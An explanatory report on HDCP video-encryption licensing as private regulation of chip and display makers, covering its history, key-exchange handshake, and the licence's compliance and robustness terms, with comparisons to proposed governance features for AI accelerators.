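# HDCP licensing as private regulation of display and chip makers, and whether a licence could bind AI accelerator vendors

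## What is HDCP, and who runs it?

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Intel developed it in the late 1990s, and an Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP LLC), licenses it to the companies that make chips, players and televisions. No statute requires manufacturers in general to include it, but almost every television and disc player on sale has it.

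A Blu-ray disc holds an encrypted film. When the player decrypts it, the film is left unprotected inside the device. A circuit in the player then checks that the connected television holds valid keys, encrypts the picture again and sends it down the cable. The television decrypts and displays it. Most viewers notice this process only when it fails and the screen stays black.

Film owners worried less about copying when video was analogue, because each successive copy of a videotape looked worse than the last. Digital copies do not degrade. Bailey (2020), in *Are Reforms to Section 1201 Needed and Warranted?*, gave a US Senate subcommittee Intel's account of what followed. In the spring of 1996 the studios were considering whether to release films on DVD, and made it clear that they would not without protection against perfect copies. Film, electronics and computer companies, including Intel,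 formed the Copy Protection Technical Working Group and worked out a plan to protect films at every step from the source to the screen. They aimed to stop ordinary customers from copying films easily and to keep copying devices out of the shops, while accepting that a skilled attacker would eventually break any encryption.

Bailey was defending a copyright law that Intel relies on, so this history is partisan, but the dates are consistent with it. The Digital Visual Interface (DVI), a connector that could carry a computer's picture to a monitor as digital pixels, dates from April 1999. The revision history in Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) lists a first draft on 1 September 1999. Intel took the next three drafts to the Working Group and published version 1.0 on 17 February 2000.

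DVI sent a perfect digital picture, unprotected, out of a socket on the back of the machine. An hour of uncompressed high-definition video at 60 frames a second fills about 1.3 terabytes, far more than a home recorder of 2000 could hold, so anyone copying a film this way would have had to compress the picture again and lose some quality. The connection still needed protection, because the plan was to protect every step.

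### Sources, displays and repeaters

A source, such as a set-top box, disc player, games console or computer graphics card, sends protected video. A display, such as a television or projector, receives the video, decrypts it and shows it. Engineers usually call a display a sink. A repeater sits between a source and a display, decrypts the video it receives, encrypts it again and passes it on. The usual example is a home-cinema receiver, which connects several sources to a television through one cable. Intel allowed for up to seven levels of repeaters and 128 devices behind a single source. "Upstream" means towards the source, and "downstream" means towards the display.

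Each of these devices needs device keys, which are secret numbers that only DCP LLC issues. The source uses them in a short exchange, called the handshake, with the device at the other end of the cable, and it withholds protected video from any device that fails.

### Who signs, and for what

Intel holds the HDCP patents. DCP LLC, a wholly owned Intel subsidiary with its office in Beaverton, Oregon, signs the contracts, issues the keys, collects the fees and can change the rules.

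An adopter is a firm that has signed the HDCP licence in order to make chips or devices. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) lets it use Intel's relevant patents, copyrights and trade secrets worldwide and buy device keys. The adopter pays US$15,000 a year plus a charge for each order of keys. Ten thousand key sets cost $3,000 (30 cents each), and a million cost $15,000 (1.5 cents each). The adopter also accepts compliance rules, which govern what a product may do with protected video, and robustness rules, which govern how well the product must resist tampering. It promises not to sue Intel or any other adopter over patents that HDCP cannot work without.

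Chip makers and television makers can both be adopters. In the contract, a "licensed component" is a part such as a chip that carries out some of HDCP but is not a finished compliant product. According to Digital Content Protection's *Licensing* page, a firm that makes only these components can sign an agreement with fewer obligations, which gives no right to buy keys or make complete products. Distributors who only resell the components have a separate agreement.

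Owners of films and television programmes can become content participants by signing a companion agreement and paying an annual fee. In return, they get some say over changes to HDCP and can enforce parts of the adopters' contract, although they are not parties to it. They can also ask for revocation, which means listing a device's public identifier as invalid so that sources can refuse to send it protected video. To keep these powers, they must not sue others in the HDCP scheme over HDCP patents.

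Content owners do not have to become content participants to require HDCP. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015), filed against a seller of devices that remove HDCP, states explicitly that they need no licence to do so. Warner Bros. writes the requirement into many of its contracts with pay-per-view and video-on-demand services. A studio that has never dealt with DCP LLC can therefore still add to the pressure on manufacturers to take a licence.

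Cable and satellite companies have a smaller role. Those that have signed their own agreement with DCP LLC are "system operators" under the contract. They can take part in arbitration over whether to revoke a device, and adopters promise not to sue them over HDCP patents as long as the operators do not sue adopters over such patents either.

Intel's benefit is less obvious. Bailey put the number of active licences to device makers at a little over 800 in 2020. At the present annual fee, that many licences would bring in roughly $12 million a year. Even with key sales included, that seems too little to matter to a company that spent more than $13 billion on research in 2019. The licence also stops DCP LLC from raising the annual fee faster than its own costs, though no such limit applies to the price of keys. Intel more likely benefits indirectly, because it sells processors for computers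 and studios will let those computers play their films.

### Versions

HDCP 1.x and HDCP 2.x are separate designs, and their dates overlap.

| Version | Date | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2000 | DVI |
| 1.1 | June 2003 | adds HDMI, the usual television connector |
| 1.2 | June 2006 | DVI and HDMI |
| 1.3 | December 2006 | adds DisplayPort, a connector common on computers |
| 2.0 | October 2008 | new design for wireless links and networks |
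| 1.4 | July 2009 | last of the 1.x line |
| 2.1 | July 2011 | revision of 2.0 |
| 2.2 | December 2012 (DisplayPort), February 2013 (HDMI) | fixes flaws in 2.0 and 2.1 |
| 2.3 | February 2018 (HDMI), January 2019 (DisplayPort) | current version |

DisplayPort already had its own protection scheme before HDCP was added to it. The trade site CDRinfo reported that the companies proposing the addition included AMD, Nvidia, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Samsung as well as Intel. By then, Intel's direct competitors in chips were helping to spread its system.

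DCP LLC redesigned HDCP for version 2.x because people had begun to connect screens over Wi-Fi, USB and ordinary computer networks, and 1.x was designed for video cables. It also promised "state-of-the-art encryption technology" when it announced the new specifications. Version 1.x uses Intel's own cipher and forty secret numbers per device, while 2.x uses standard public algorithms. A 2.x device can work with a 1.x device only if it also contains the older system or has a converter in between. The redesign came two years before someone published the 1.x master key in 2010, so it cannot have been a response to the leak. Existing adopters kept their contract and only had to sign an addendum to use 2.x.

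Version 2.2 became the commercially important version because it arrived in time for ultra-high-definition (4K) video. By the end of 2015, DCP LLC and Warner Bros. were calling it the only widely adopted protection for 4K video sent to a display.

HDCP 2.3 seems to be the latest version. *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (Parrish and Freedman, 2026), a May 2026 draft for the World Wide Web Consortium, lists nothing later, and its editors, one at Google and the other at Netflix, would probably know of a successor. The latest news on DCP LLC's own site is about money, chiefly a fee increase that took effect in March 2024 (Digital Content Protection, *Notice of HDCP 2.x Device Key Fee Increase*, 2023). AIMS's *HKEP Capability* (2026), a draft test for professional equipment that sends video over networks, is still written for version 2.3 and leaves HDCP compliance to DCP LLC's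 procedures.

### How widespread it is

The latest first-hand count of adopters is the 800-odd licences of September 2020. At the end of 2015, Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. gave a figure of over 550, which included resellers and content owners as well as manufacturers. The number of manufacturers must therefore have grown by more than the difference between the two figures.

Brands that sell compliant products must outnumber the eight hundred signatories many times over, because one signature covers a company and every firm it controls, and anyone may sell a compliant product once an adopter has finished it.

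There is no first-hand count of HDCP devices. Bailey said that DCP LLC had issued tens of billions of keys, but the number of devices is lower by an unknown amount, because one device can use several sets of keys and the smallest order on the price list is for ten thousand, so some may go unused. HDMI shipments provide a rough check. HDMI Licensing Administrator (2025), the HDMI licensing body, counted almost 14 billion HDMI devices shipped through 2024, and a report of its June 2026 presentation, *HDMI Licensing Administrator* (2026), gives a total above 15 billion. Some of those devices lack HDCP, and many have been thrown away.

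How much video HDCP protects is a better measure than either. Bailey says every known delivery system that sends video over HDMI uses HDCP to protect copyrighted material. Bailey was speaking for the licensor's parent company, but the US Copyright Office, which had no stake in the matter, also described HDCP in 2018 as the industry standard for protecting video in transit to a display.

### Rules by contract

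Private regulation means rules for an industry that a private body sets and enforces, here through a contract. HDCP's compliance and robustness rules are much like product regulation, since they govern how engineers design a television, apply equally to competing firms, and carry penalties for violations. However, the obligation to follow them comes from the contract rather than from a statute.

The HDCP licence binds only those who sign it, whereas a statute binds everyone within a state's territory, whether they agree or not. A company that makes monitors without HDCP owes DCP LLC nothing, though its customers cannot watch much on them. The licence is therefore a weak tool against anyone who does not want to join. When DCP LLC and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, the Chinese seller of HDCP-removing devices, they brought their claims under two federal statutes, not the licence.

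The licence can bind the firms that sign it more widely than a statute could. American legislation has limited force over a factory in Shenzhen, but an adopter anywhere in the world takes on the same duties, and one with no place of business in New York, California or Oregon must appoint an agent there to receive court papers. The obligations also extend along the supply chain, because a chip maker may in general sell its licensed components only to other firms that have signed with DCP LLC. A television maker that wants the chips therefore has to sign too.

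Changing the rules is also easier than changing a law, which requires a legislature to pass an amendment. Digital Content Protection's licence lets the company alter the specification and the rules as it "deems necessary or appropriate". Adopters then have eighteen months to follow a new specification and twelve to follow new compliance or robustness rules. The licence bars changes that would stop existing products from working with new ones or materially raise the cost or complexity of building HDCP in. A firm that dislikes a permitted change has no vote on it and can only leave, which would mean giving up the keys.

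AI accelerators, the chips that train or run AI models, raise the same problem of getting rival manufacturers to build in one restriction. They include data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and chips are easier to count and track than software, so some researchers and legislators want accelerators to carry governance features. One such feature would check roughly where a chip is. Another, attestation, has the chip produce a signed record of what it is and what software it runs, which an outsider can verify. Governments could use these features to enforce export controls or to check compliance with an agreement on large training runs. The features are much less useful if one big vendor leaves them out, since the buyers with most to hide would go to that vendor, and a company that adds them alone risks losing sales. No single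 government has authority over every maker. AMD and Nvidia, which backed HDCP on DisplayPort two decades ago, both now sell accelerators.

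## How do the keys shut out an unlicensed device?

A disc player and a television from different manufacturers have to agree on an encryption key as soon as they are connected, without a password or an internet connection. HDCP 1.x does this with secret numbers that DCP LLC computes in advance and manufacturers store in their devices. Two devices with genuine numbers always arrive at the same key, but a device with invented numbers arrives at a different one, so the player does not send it the film.

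### The 1.x handshake

Every 1.x device holds a public identifier and forty secret device keys. The identifier, called a key selection vector, is a string of twenty ones and twenty zeros. About 138 billion such strings exist, so at most that many devices can have a unique identifier. Each device key is a 56-bit number, between zero and about 72 quadrillion.

The handshake that Intel specified for a player and a television runs as follows:

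1. The player sends its identifier and a fresh 64-bit random number. The television replies with its own identifier and a flag that shows whether it is a repeater.
2. The player checks that the television's identifier has twenty ones and twenty zeros, and that it is not on DCP LLC's list of revoked devices.
3. Each device uses the other's identifier to choose among its own keys. Wherever the other's identifier has a one, the device takes its own key in that position. It adds up the twenty keys it has taken and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2^56 (addition "modulo 2^56").
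4. Each device feeds this total and the random number into HDCP's cipher. Out come a session key, for encrypting the video, and a 16-bit check value.
5. The television has 100 milliseconds to make its check value available. If it equals the player's, the player starts sending encrypted video.

The total never crosses the cable. An eavesdropper sees two identifiers, a random number and a check value, but cannot do the addition without one device's secret keys. The same two devices always reach the same total, so they need the random number to avoid using the same session key every time.

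Without the check in step 2, a manufacturer could pass authentication with a television whose identifier and keys were all zeros. The player would select none of its keys and get a total of zero, and the television would add up its zeros and get the same total, so the two would match.

Once the handshake succeeds, the player encrypts the picture pixel by pixel. Each pixel's colour takes up 24 bits, which the player combines with 24 random-looking bits that the cipher produces for that pixel. The television generates the same stream of random-looking bits and uses it to recover the picture.

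A television with the wrong total would still produce the right 16-bit check value about once in 65,536 attempts, but its session key would be wrong, so the picture would be noise. The player also compares a new pair of check values about every two seconds and treats the connection as unauthenticated when they differ.

### Why both totals match

The two devices add up different numbers, so something must make their totals agree. In the simplest version of the scheme, DCP LLC keeps a secret matrix D, a table of numbers with forty rows and forty columns. The matrix is symmetric, so swapping the row and column gives the same number. For example, the number in row 3, column 8 equals the number in row 8, column 3.

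Write a device's identifier as a column v of zeros and ones. DCP LLC computes that device's forty keys as Dv, which amounts to adding together the columns of D where v has ones. A second device, with identifier w, gets the keys Dw. In the handshake, the first device adds its own keys at the positions where w has ones, which gives w·Dv. The second device computes v·Dw. The two are equal:

w·Dv = v·Dw (modulo 2^56)

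Each total is a sum of 400 entries of D. The first device's total covers the rows where w has ones and the columns where v has ones, and the second device's total covers the entries with those rows and columns swapped. Because D is symmetric, the two totals are equal.

A small example has four-digit identifiers with two ones each, and arithmetic modulo 16. The secret matrix is:

```
3  7  2  5
7  1  8  4
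2  8  6  9
5  4  9  2
```

Device A has the identifier 1100, so its keys are the sum of the first two columns, (10, 8, 10, 9). Device B has the identifier 1010, so its keys are the sum of the first and third columns, (5, 15, 8, 14).

When the two connect, A reads ones in the first and third positions of B's identifier and adds its own first and third keys: 10 + 10 = 20. B reads ones in the first and second positions of A's identifier and adds its own first and second keys: 5 + 15 = 20. Dividing 20 by 16 leaves a remainder of 4, so both devices hold the same number, although neither has received the matrix or the other's keys.

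Suppose a manufacturer without a licence builds a device. It picks the identifier 0110, which has the right number of ones, and invents the keys (2, 9, 4, 7). Connected to this device, A adds its second and third keys, 8 + 10 = 18, and gets 2. The imitation adds its first and second keys, 2 + 9, and gets 11, so the handshake fails. The genuine keys for 0110 are (9, 9, 14, 13), and the first two add up to 18, which gives 2, the same as A's result.

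Adjusting the keys to satisfy one device would not make them work with the others. If the manufacturer somehow learned that A required a 2, it could choose first and second keys that produced a 2. But B, given the same identifier, adds 15 + 8 = 23 and requires a 7, which the imitation's first and third keys would have to produce. Every other device on the market imposes its own condition, and in practice only keys computed from the matrix meet them all. The manufacturer could copy a genuine television's public identifier, but it would still lack the secret keys that go with it.

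In the full-size system, the same kind of guess has one chance in 72 quadrillion of giving the right total for a given player. Intel published a worked example at that size, in which a transmitter and a receiver each add twenty 56-bit numbers. The two sets have no number in common, but both add up to 5309c7d22fcecc in hexadecimal.

Intel chose this arithmetic because adding twenty numbers takes very little circuitry. HDCP's designers told Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues that the whole system had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the elementary circuits of a chip (*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, 2001). The only ready-made design the paper cites for RSA, a standard public-key system, took 18,000 gates by itself. HDCP's key exchange closely resembles an earlier one that the cryptographer Rolf Blom published in the 1980s.

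The published specification leaves out how DCP LLC generates the keys. This hardly matters, because Crosby and colleagues proved that any method that makes the totals match can be written as a 40-by-40 matrix, D. The matrix need not be symmetric, since the totals also match if players get their keys from D and televisions get theirs from D with its rows and columns exchanged. Either way, every HDCP 1.x device depends on a secret table of 1,600 numbers, which would fit in about 11 kilobytes. Because the scheme is so simple, attackers with enough device keys could work backwards to the matrix.

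### The 2.x handshake

HDCP 2.x replaces the matrix with public-key cryptography, in which keys come in pairs. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt the message or produce the signature. Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2012) sets out the design for version 2.2.

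DCP LLC gives each television a pair of 1024-bit RSA keys and a certificate. The 522-byte certificate contains the television's 40-bit identifier (now called a receiver ID), its public key and DCP LLC's signature. Each player contains DCP LLC's public key to check the signature. Players and televisions also contain the same 128-bit secret number, the global constant, which DCP LLC provides only to adopters.

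The player starts the handshake by sending a random number, and the television replies with its certificate. The player checks the certificate's signature and the revocation list, and stops if either check fails. It then picks a random 128-bit master key, encrypts it with the television's public key and sends it. The television decrypts the master key with its private key, uses it to compute a 256-bit response to the player's random number, and returns the response within one second. The player computes the response itself and compares the two.

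An unlicensed manufacturer can generate its own RSA key pair, but it cannot get DCP LLC's signature on the certificate, so its television fails the first check. It could copy a certificate from a genuine television, since certificates are not secret. The copy would pass the signature check, but without the matching private key the unlicensed television could not recover the master key, so its response would be wrong.

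The next step tests whether the television is nearby. The player sends another random number and must receive the correct reply within 7 milliseconds. Without this limit, someone could forward the messages over the internet and have a licensed television in another city unlock the film. The test is rough, because a signal at the speed of light could travel about 1,000 kilometres and back in that time, so the limit relies on the delays that real networks add. The player may also try up to 1,024 times before giving up. Newer devices can work out the reply in advance, so that a slow chip is not mistaken for a distant one.

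The player then picks a random session key, sends it in encrypted form, and waits at least 200 milliseconds before encrypting the video. It encrypts the video with AES, a public standard cipher, using a key that combines the session key and the global constant.

The constant matters most for keeping out unlicensed players. In 1.x, both devices need genuine keys to reach the right total. In 2.x, only the television has a certificate, and it never checks whether the player is licensed, so a manufacturer could build a player that completed every step of the handshake using only the published text. Without the constant, however, the player would encrypt the video with the wrong AES key, and the television would show noise.

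The constant is a weaker barrier than the certificate because it is the same in every device. If it leaked from one device, DCP LLC could not change it without cutting off all the others. An unlicensed television with the constant would still need a signed certificate. No device contains the signing key, so opening up televisions does not reveal it.

### Repeaters and older devices

An unlicensed television cannot get round these checks by connecting through a licensed home-cinema receiver. The receiver is a repeater, so it must do its own handshake with each device plugged into it. It also sends the player a list of identifiers for all the devices further down the chain, with a code that reveals tampering. The player checks each identifier against the revocation list. Version 2.2 allows four levels of repeaters and 32 devices in all, far fewer than the original version 1.0 allowed.

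Version 2.2 can also exclude some licensed devices. The software that supplies a film can have the player mark it as "Type 1", and neither the player nor any repeater may then send it to a device that has only HDCP 1.x. A television maker whose valid keys are only for 1.x can therefore lose access to some films.

### Why copying the specification is not enough

Almost everything described so far is public. Parrish and Freedman list addresses on DCP LLC's website for the HDCP specifications covering HDMI, DisplayPort and other connections. An appendix to the 2.2 specification contains DCP LLC's full public key. Intel's original specification includes four sets of sample keys so that engineers can test their circuits. Intel called these keys facsimiles. They presumably come from a different matrix, since otherwise any reader could have used them in a product.

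The specifications carry a notice that anyone who implements them needs a licence from DCP LLC. With most technical standards, a notice like this is only a legal barrier. A factory that ignores the patents on an ordinary connector can still make one that works, and the patent owner has to find the factory and sue it in a country where the patent is valid. Patents also generally expire after twenty years. A factory that ignores the HDCP licence doesn't get the secret keys, so its product fails the first time a customer tries to play a protected film. The keys have no expiry date and work the same way in every country.

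Intel supplies most of the circuit. Its *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection*, part of the documentation for its programmable chips, describes ready-made designs for HDCP versions 1.4 and 2.3. The 1.4 design for players reads the identifier and the forty device keys from a separate memory. The manufacturer has to fill that memory with what Intel calls "DCP-issued production keys", and the design is useless without them, though otherwise complete.

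Because devices depend on its keys, DCP LLC avoids much of the work of a regulator. Every player tests the television connected to it, so DCP LLC does not need inspectors to find televisions from firms that have not signed a licence. *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), calls HDCP "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". This is a critic's view, but it describes the keys' effect on manufacturers well.

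This exclusion applies only to protected video. A player requires the handshake only when the software or disc system supplying the video requests protection. If the television fails the handshake, the player can still send it what Digital Content Protection LLC calls "low-value content", such as an on-screen message, without encryption. A monitor without HDCP therefore works well for spreadsheets and home videos. A player without HDCP can also send an unencrypted picture to any television, although its maker still has to obtain films to play on it. The keys put pressure on manufacturers only to the extent that the owners of desirable films insist on protection.

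The handshake shows that a device holds keys issued by DCP LLC, but not whether the device handles the video afterwards as the licence requires. A licensed firm could in principle build a box that passed every check and then saved a perfect copy of the film or sent it out through an unprotected socket. HDCP has no equivalent of the attestation proposed for AI accelerators, so DCP LLC has to control the behaviour of licensed devices through the contract, which manufacturers sign to get the keys.

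## What must a chip or display maker do under the licence?

A firm that signs the HDCP licence must control who gets its chips, limit what its products do with protected video, and make those products hard to tamper with. The March 2024 revision of the licence from Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP) sets these terms for HDCP 1.x, and an addendum sets them for HDCP 2.x. DCP does not seem to have issued a newer version, although its list of available agreements gives no revision dates.

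Much of the main licence is old, and its statement of purpose matches Digital Content Protection's August 2007 version word for word. The stricter requirements are in the addendum, which replaces whole clauses of the licence, including all the robustness rules.

A firm's duties depend on what it sells. The maker of a finished television is responsible for everything the television does with protected video. A chip maker usually cannot take on that responsibility, because much depends on what another company builds around the chip. Its main duty is to sell the chip only to other firms that have signed the licence. If the chip contains device keys, the chip must also meet the robustness rules.

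### From the chip designer to the shop

Suppose a company with no factory of its own designs a receiver chip for a 4K television. The company signs the licence and the addendum, and names one employee to receive the keys from DCP LLC. It must keep the keys in a locked safe or in encrypted storage that only approved employees can reach, and record each time they access the keys. It gives DCP LLC those employees' names in writing before they see any keys. The engineers can test the unfinished design with facsimile keys.

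The promise of secrecy lasts until three years after the last commercial use of HDCP, or until copyright expires on the last work that HDCP protects, whichever is later. A studio film released in 2026 stays in copyright in the United States for 95 years, so the promise runs into the 2120s at least.

An outside factory can make the chips without signing anything with DCP LLC. The designer remains responsible for the factory's conduct, and the chips must carry the brand of the designer or of a customer entitled to buy them. If the factory needs to see keys or other confidential material, it signs a non-disclosure agreement with the designer that is at least as strict as the designer's promises to DCP LLC. DCP LLC and the content participants can enforce that agreement directly against the factory.

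Under the main licence, the designer may sell its chips only to another adopter, an approved associate such as a licensed distributor, or Intel. Just before delivery, the designer must verify that the buyer holds a licence and must have no reason to believe otherwise. It does not have to find out what the buyer does with the chips afterwards.

Analog Devices, an American chip maker, makes this check by looking up buyers of its decrypting chips on DCP LLC's published list of licensees, according to its support site, EngineerZone. It does so even when the chip is part of a demonstration board. An adopter can ask DCP LLC to keep its licence secret until it announces a product, so such a buyer presumably has to prove its status in some other way.

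Chip makers appear to be stricter than the main licence requires. It lets them lend chips to unlicensed firms for evaluation if the firms sign a non-disclosure agreement and return the chips. But when a prospective customer asked on EngineerZone for one sample of the ADV7612, an HDMI receiver chip with keys inside, and offered to sign any confidentiality agreement, Analog Devices refused, to avoid "significant legal culpability". Texas Instruments told a user of its forum that it could not send even one sample to a firm without a licence. The size of the damages in the contract may explain this caution, as may the addendum, which bans supplying keyed chips to non-adopters and makes no exception for loans.

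A display maker that doesn't need to show protected films can avoid the licence by using chips without HDCP. In *Do we need HDCP adaptor license in order to buy DS90UH928QSQX/NOPB*, KPK asked Texas Instruments about one of its video chips. The company's staff replied that buyers needed a licence for that chip, but not for an alternate version without HDCP. They added that if a licensed contract manufacturer (a firm that assembles products for other brands) buys the chips and passes them on to a customer, the customer should have a licence too.

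The addendum tightens the rules for distributors. A designer may sell a chip with working keys only to an adopter that has signed the addendum, and never to a reseller. A distributor can handle keyed chips only if the designer has locked them so that they perform no HDCP function until the designer gives an adopter the means to unlock them. Practice may be looser, since Analog Devices ships receiver chips with embedded keys to distributors that hold reseller licences. Those may be 1.x chips sold on the older terms, but the addendum's definition of a keyed chip seems broad enough to cover them.

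The addendum also requires the designer to record, for every keyed chip, which company received it and the chip's receiver ID or an equivalent means of tracing it. The designer must keep these records for three years and give them to DCP LLC on request, and failure to keep them is a material breach of the contract. If someone extracts a television's keys and copies them into other devices, DCP LLC can use the records to work out which manufacturer bought the original chip. But many televisions last longer than three years, so the designer may have deleted the record by the time an old set's keys are found in other devices. DCP LLC would still know which adopter it had issued the keys to.

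The television maker solders the chip onto a circuit board, adds its own software and is responsible for the complete product. Neither the shop that sells the television nor the viewer signs anything with Digital Content Protection LLC. Its contracts extend beyond manufacturers only in professional video, where it has a separate agreement for companies that install HDCP Professional systems.

### Identifiers and privacy

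A television sends its identifier to every player that connects to it, so the identifier could be used for tracking. To prevent this, the licence has a privacy clause that lets adopters use keys and identifiers only to authenticate devices and manage revocation. Adopters may not use them to identify a person, or help to create a means of collecting information about a person or a device. The clause still binds a firm that has given up its licence.

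The licence does not bind companies that never signed it. Under the addendum, a player must pass on the receiver IDs of all connected displays and repeaters if the system supplying the video requests them. A streaming service that has no contract with DCP LLC could therefore receive a television's identifier without having promised anything about its use, although other contracts or privacy law might restrict that use.

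A licence meant to show where AI accelerators are would need different terms from HDCP's. Location checks collect information about individual devices, which HDCP adopters promise not to do. The requirement to keep tracing records would be easier to copy, but those records end with the first manufacturer to buy the chip, and an export-control agency would mostly want to know about later sales.

### Parts that anyone may buy

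The restriction on selling components would cause trouble in the computer market, where customers often assemble the source themselves. For example, someone may buy a graphics card in a shop, fit it into a computer and install a film player. If the card were an ordinary licensed component, the shop could not sell it to that customer.

The licence has an exception for "licensed source components", parts designed only for sources and meant to work with other such parts. Their makers may sell them in any commercially reasonable way. In return, each part must meet the robustness rules that otherwise apply to finished products. It must also keep the keys secret when the work is split between parts, such as a graphics card and a program from another company.

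The contract gives no reason for treating sources this way but not displays. A likely reason is that a source part only encrypts video, whereas a buyer could use a receiver chip bought on its own to decrypt a film sent over the cable. Analog Devices makes the same distinction, restricting sales of receivers and transceivers, which can decrypt.

The addendum makes the exception less clear for 2.x. It allows components containing a device key to be sold only to adopters, and its definition of a device key includes the global constant inside every 2.x source. Taken literally, this would stop shops from selling many graphics cards. Shops sell them anyway, so presumably DCP LLC either does not apply the restriction to source parts or does not class the cards as components.

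Manufacturers can also sell a product with HDCP built in but switched off, which the contract calls a "robust inactive product". It must contain no keys or other highly confidential material, and it cannot show protected video until its maker sends an update that activates HDCP. A computer company can therefore install the software on every machine and activate it only where a customer needs it. The update must make the product meet the full standard, and the inactive version must be as hard to tamper with as an active one.

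### What a product may do with the picture

The compliance rules apply to video and sound from the moment the player encrypts them with HDCP to send over the cable, and they still apply after a device decrypts them. Before then, the player's maker must follow an upstream licence, which is the licence for another protection system, such as the one on Blu-ray discs.

A display may not copy protected video, but it may hold pictures in memory for as long as it needs to show or process them, for example to adjust the brightness or put a second picture in the corner. It may also freeze a single frame. A television that let viewers pause a film arriving over HDMI and resume it ten minutes later would probably break the rule against copying. The same television could record a programme from its own aerial without breaching the licence, because HDCP never encrypted that programme.

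A display may not have an analogue output for protected video, since anyone could connect a recorder to it. It may send the video out digitally only if it is also a repeater. The rules on sound are much looser. A television can send analogue sound of any quality to headphones or an amplifier. Under 1.x, uncompressed digital sound is generally limited to 48,000 samples a second and 16 bits per channel, roughly CD quality, but the addendum drops that limit.

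A repeater, such as a home-cinema receiver, may not copy protected video or send it out in analogue form. It must encrypt the video again with HDCP before passing it on to a television.

The 1.x rules allow one other option, a short-range link between parts of a single product that uses a different protection system approved by Digital Content Protection. The licence lists eight such systems, most of them wireless, from Sony, Samsung, Analog Devices and others. Digital Content Protection stopped accepting new systems for approval at the end of 2008, two months after it published HDCP 2.0, which could itself protect wireless links. It approved the last three during 2009, presumably from applications it already had. The addendum removes this option for 2.x repeaters, so they must use HDCP on every digital video output.

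The licence does not limit the kinds of video that a source, such as a player, may encrypt, and it does not list the films that need protection. The source's main duty is to tell the upstream system accurately whether encryption is working on all the relevant outputs, whether any connected device is on the revocation list, and whether the source has processed any new version of that list. The disc system or streaming software can then decide whether to release the film.

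Every display also needs its own identifier and set of keys. Under HDCP 1.x, a repeater needs one set for its input and another for each output, so a home-cinema receiver with two outputs uses three. Sharing keys between products would make manufacturing simpler, but DCP LLC could not revoke a stolen set without cutting off every product that used it.

### How well it must resist tampering

A television could follow all these rules when it left the factory and still be easy to modify. The robustness rules therefore ban any switch, button or jumper (a small removable connector) that would turn the protection off or expose decrypted video. The ban also covers service menus, hidden remote-control commands, and circuit-board wiring that someone could cut for the same purpose.

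The 1.x rules bar displays and repeaters from carrying decrypted video on internal connections meant for user upgrades, such as expansion card slots. Hardware must be built so that swapping parts to get around the protection carries a serious risk of disabling HDCP altogether. Soldering a chip rather than socketing it may be enough to meet this requirement. Software must disguise how it works and check itself for alterations.

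The contract defines resistance to attack in terms of the tools an attacker would need. The addendum sets a higher standard for HDCP's "core functions" than for everything else. These functions include encrypting and decrypting video and handling the most important keys.

| Attacker's tools | Examples | 1.x products and non-core 2.x functions | 2.x core functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely available | screwdrivers, clips, soldering irons | must withstand | must withstand |
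| Specialised | memory-chip readers, debuggers, decompilers | must withstand | must withstand |
| Professional software | disassemblers, penetration-testing tools | may fail, but only with difficulty | must withstand |
| Professional hardware | logic analysers, chip disassembly systems | may fail, but only with difficulty | may fail, but only with difficulty |

Neither standard covers professional equipment that is available only under a non-disclosure agreement, or devices sold specifically to defeat HDCP. The licence does not define "only with difficulty" in money or hours. The rules seem to have been written for hobbyists and small workshops. A government that wanted to unlock a smuggled AI accelerator would have professional hardware tools, so a licence for accelerators would need a stricter test.

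A manufacturer of HDCP 1.x products can protect its keys with software alone if the software hides them well enough. For 2.x products, the manufacturer must build the protection of core functions on a "hardware root of trust", a set of security functions in the chip that software cannot alter. When a television starts up, this hardware checks that the HDCP firmware is genuine before the firmware runs. If someone has changed the firmware, HDCP should stop working.

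The hardware must also tie the private key to one television. A manufacturer might do this by encrypting the key with a second key unique to that set, so that copying the set's memory into another television would not give it a usable private key. The 2.x rules also prohibit active debugging ports and test points that would let someone defeat the protection. They allow decrypted video to cross an expansion slot if the product re-encrypts it first.

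These demands are the part of the licence closest to what researchers want from AI accelerators. An accelerator that ran altered firmware could sign a false report about itself, so attestation also needs a root of trust. HDCP shows that competing chip makers will accept a contract that requires one. But the addendum leaves the design to each manufacturer and does not require the hardware to prove to an outsider that it works.

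The addendum replaces the 1.x robustness rules, for firms that sign it, with text that refers throughout to the 2.x specification. This leaves it unclear what standard those firms must meet for products that have only HDCP 1.x.

### Who checks the product

Under the 1.x rules, the manufacturer must carry out its own tests and analysis and give copies of the rules to the supervisors in charge of design and production. DCP LLC does not inspect or approve a television before it goes on sale. The licence includes a checklist of nineteen questions, which DCP LLC strongly recommends that firms complete for every model. The form has a space for the test engineer's name, and the firm does not have to send the form to anyone.

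Some of the questions require a practical test. In one, the engineer searches the product's stored software for device keys with an ordinary text-search tool. In another, the engineer changes one random byte of the program and confirms that it no longer runs. Most of the other questions require a written explanation, for example of how the product stores its keys.

The checklist is old enough to give SoftICE, a program long out of production, as its example of a common debugging tool. It is also less strict than the rules, which ban service menus that can defeat the protection, because it lets a manufacturer disclose such a menu and describe how it will prevent misuse. The 2.x robustness rules contain no checklist and no explicit duty to test before release, although a manufacturer would struggle to meet them without testing.

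Outside testing is voluntary. According to Digital Content Protection's *A Note about Licensing and Compliance*, firms should have each model tested before release, and the company has authorised test centres and approved protocol analysers. The analysers imitate a player or a television and check how the product responds. A pass is not a certificate. The test does not determine whether the product meets the compliance or robustness rules, so a television with a hidden menu for recording films could presumably pass.

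Under the test terms in Digital Content Protection (2007), a firm that disagrees with a result has 30 days to appeal to DCP LLC's laboratory, whose decision is final. The firm also agrees that the test centre may send its logs and other records to the laboratory on request. Because the test is voluntary, a manufacturer that takes it may be giving DCP LLC evidence of its own mistakes that it could have kept to itself.

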